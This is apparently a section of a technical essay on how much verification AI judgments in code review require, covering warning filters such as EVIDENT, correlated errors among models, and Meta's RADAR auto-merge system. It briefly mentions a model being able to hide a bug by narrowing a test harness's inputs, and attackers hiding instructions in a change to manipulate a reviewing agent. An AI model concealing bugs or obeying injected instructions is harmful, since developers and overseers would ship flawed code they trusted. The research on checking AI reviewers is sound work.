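A model's opinion is usually enough for *explaining code* when the reader will soon test the explanation, as with the crash hint. An explanation that goes into the documentation needs more checking, because later readers may rely on it without checking it themselves.

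*Reporting a bug* calls for a witness, preferably one that runs in the real program. Maintainers spend time on every report, but the person who sends a false one often doesn't share that burden. For a reporter who hopes for a reward and loses nothing by being wrong, L is 0 and so is the threshold. Rules that require a reproducer, like the Linux kernel's, shift some of the work back to the reporter.

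A proposed fix needs its own check, because automatically applying every fix would break working code. When Farrag's models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. But when they rejected programs that still appeared correct after all the checks, 35 of their 121 edits failed the tests or didn't run.

*Approving a rewrite* requires a claim about all inputs, so a developer needs a checked argument or a proof unless a mistake would be easy to undo. Structured reasoning alone is risky here because Claude Opus 4.5, even with a template, judged about one in six pairs of non-equivalent patches to be equivalent.

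*Certifying a component* is the case where it is hardest to judge how much checking is enough, because the certifier doesn't know who will use the component or how much a failure would harm them. A proof about the compiled code is the best option if the property matters enough to justify it. The certifier should also list the certificate's assumptions in it, as Keles recommends.

### Dismissing a warning

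A warning about a possible bug is worth raising on weak evidence. If reading the warning takes 30 minutes and missing a real bug wastes 50 hours, a developer should read any warning with more than about a 1% chance of being real. A tool should therefore dismiss a warning only if there is about a 99% chance that it is false.

Dismissing a warning also means claiming that no run can fail, and developers rarely notice a mistake, because the filter has removed the warning.

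*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in an Android audio driver that both an AI filter and human reviewers had overlooked. The code rejects any value above 16, then uses the value as the limit of a loop that fills a 16-element array. This check is not enough, because the value is a 64-bit number that can be negative, and the program later stores it in 32 bits. For example, −(2³² − 17) passes the check and becomes 17, so the loop writes past the end of the array.

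To decide whether to dismiss a warning, the tool EVIDENT has the model build a small program around the suspect code, then relies on Frama-C, not the model, to determine whether the error can occur in it. The model could still hide a bug, for instance by limiting the program's input to numbers from 0 to 16. EVIDENT therefore makes each numeric input cover the full range of its type and checks that the program still reaches the suspect line along the path in the warning. If any check fails or Frama-C can't rule out the error, EVIDENT keeps the warning.

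Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with two systems in which the model makes the decision, BugLens and the coding agent Codex. All three used GPT-5.5 on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were real bugs. The last column applies the invented costs above to their results.

| Filter | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Accuracy | Total cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
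| None | 0 | 0 | 20.0% | 100 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% | 929 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% | 583 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% | 730 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% | 49 |

EVIDENT is the least accurate of the four filters, but developers lose by far the least time to its warnings and missed bugs. Under these time estimates, the other three are worse than no filter. BugLens would be a better choice than EVIDENT only if each missed bug wasted less than about 1.4 hours, because BugLens saves developers from reading 39 more warnings but loses 14 bugs.

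EVIDENT's safeguards matter, as does its use of Frama-C. A version that let the model choose the inputs and skipped the checks dismissed nine real bugs, and a version that kept the checks but let the model make the final decision dismissed four.

The full version could still miss bugs, because its checks don't prove that the small program preserves every bug. It missed none of 40 bugs, but that result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. Filters that let the model decide may do better elsewhere, and *Trusting the Tool* cites industrial systems that remove most false alarms while still catching most real problems. EVIDENT costs about $0.50 and takes about ten minutes per warning, so the extra safety is cheap for drivers like these.

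### When a second model agrees

Asking another model is an easy way to look for confirmation. Suppose each of two models accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for the share of false claims that both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

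Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' rates of accepting false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on claims outside programming and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their text answers. If ρ is 0.25 and each model accepts 10% of false claims, the chance that both accept a given false claim is 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09, or about 3.3%.

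Correlation between the models' errors can change a decision. Suppose 5% of patches are buggy and both models approve every good patch. One model's approval would be right 99.5% of the time. Two approvals would be right 99.95% of the time if the errors were independent, which is enough for the payments patch, but 99.83% of the time if the errors had a correlation of 0.25, which is not enough.

Choosing a model from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues also used probes, which read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its text. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share was slightly higher for models from different families than for models from the same family.

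Checking an answer with more models also has limits, because their errors are often correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so using better models doesn't necessarily solve this.

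Programs written by AI also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program. They had coding agents write 48 versions and ran them on a million inputs. On 429 inputs at least two versions failed, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

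Voting among the versions still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the versions had failed independently.

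A second model is more useful for finding problems than for confirming that there are none. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. The study is small, and Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against the original output. Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors, so work can still contain mistakes after its author has fixed everything the reviewers found.

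### How teams set their rules

Companies that use AI review have to choose these thresholds. Trębacz and colleagues accepted missing some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. This choice in effect counts lost trust as part of L. Code authors at OpenAI change their code in response to about 53% of the AI reviewer's comments.

Other teams may reasonably choose differently. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compares 15 review tools and finds that the top five change with the weight given to precision and recall. A team that uses someone else's weights may pick the wrong tool for its own priorities.

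Meta goes further and lets some changes into its codebase with no human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the system, RADAR, which has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. A change written by an AI agent generally has to pass several tests:

- It can't touch open-source code, code subject to financial reporting rules, or code that requires extra reviews.
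- A risk model must rank it among the safest 20% of changes, or the safest 50% if it comes from an approved type of task with a good record.
- The task must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and must have a low rate of reverted changes.
- An AI reviewer must find only safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code, and rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

Approved changes then wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them. The default is stricter for changes written by people, and only the safest 5% qualify. The model rates its own confidence, so a score of 8 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right.

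Changes that RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. RADAR selects the easy changes, so these figures don't show that AI review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues mention a setting at which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, unflagged changes would cause incidents at about one-thirteenth the rate of flagged ones before any review.

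The opposite danger is trusting the reviewer too much. Trębacz and colleagues call this a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee, but they don't measure it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers indirect evidence from open-source AI projects on GitHub. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes that used AI and 46% for changes that didn't, so trust in AI-written code can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers may be reading less carefully, leaving routine comments to an AI reviewer, or finding fewer problems.

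Developers have also ignored AI reviewers. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports that 60% of valid comments from people led to a change, but only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI tools did. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a developer can also apply a suggestion or close a discussion without fixing the underlying problem. None of these studies tests whether developers miss more bugs after seeing an AI approval, which is what a team most needs to know.

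### The case for testing and rollback

Many engineers would say this effort should go elsewhere. Lahiri notes that developers have stuck with review and testing because they are the cost-effective way to gain confidence in the code that ships. His experiment also assumes that nobody can simply run the program. That might be true of a device driver that needs special hardware, but most software is easy to run.

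Fast rollback also lowers the threshold for skipping review. Meta releases changes in stages, watches for problems and can quickly undo a change. Suppose this means a bad patch wastes 2 hours instead of 50. If skipping review saves 30 minutes, the threshold falls from 99% to 80%, and an AI reviewer's approval would often be enough. Skipping a review can also save much more than the reviewer's own time, because authors have to wait for reviews to start. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review was often hours.

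*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should replace human inspection, with several agents required to agree before a change goes in. The paper acknowledges that a model may miss the kinds of fault it tends to write, and warns that an attacker could hide instructions in a proposed change to manipulate the reviewing agent. Error rates measured on ordinary code are a poor guide to the risk of such an attack, because the attacker can keep trying until a change gets through.

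*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) is more moderate and recommends matching the review to the risk. A high-risk change may need independent analysis, tests written by both people and models, and a trial release to a few users, while a documentation change may need far less. This is a sensible default for software that a team can update at any time.

Testing and rollback work less well when the first failure does lasting harm. Restoring an old version of a program doesn't undo a leaked password or a stolen payment. Rollback also depends on somebody noticing the problem, and a security hole may produce no visible errors until an attacker uses it. A staged release to a few users would almost certainly have missed the overflow in Java's binary search, but an SMT solver can find it from one line of code and a short specification.
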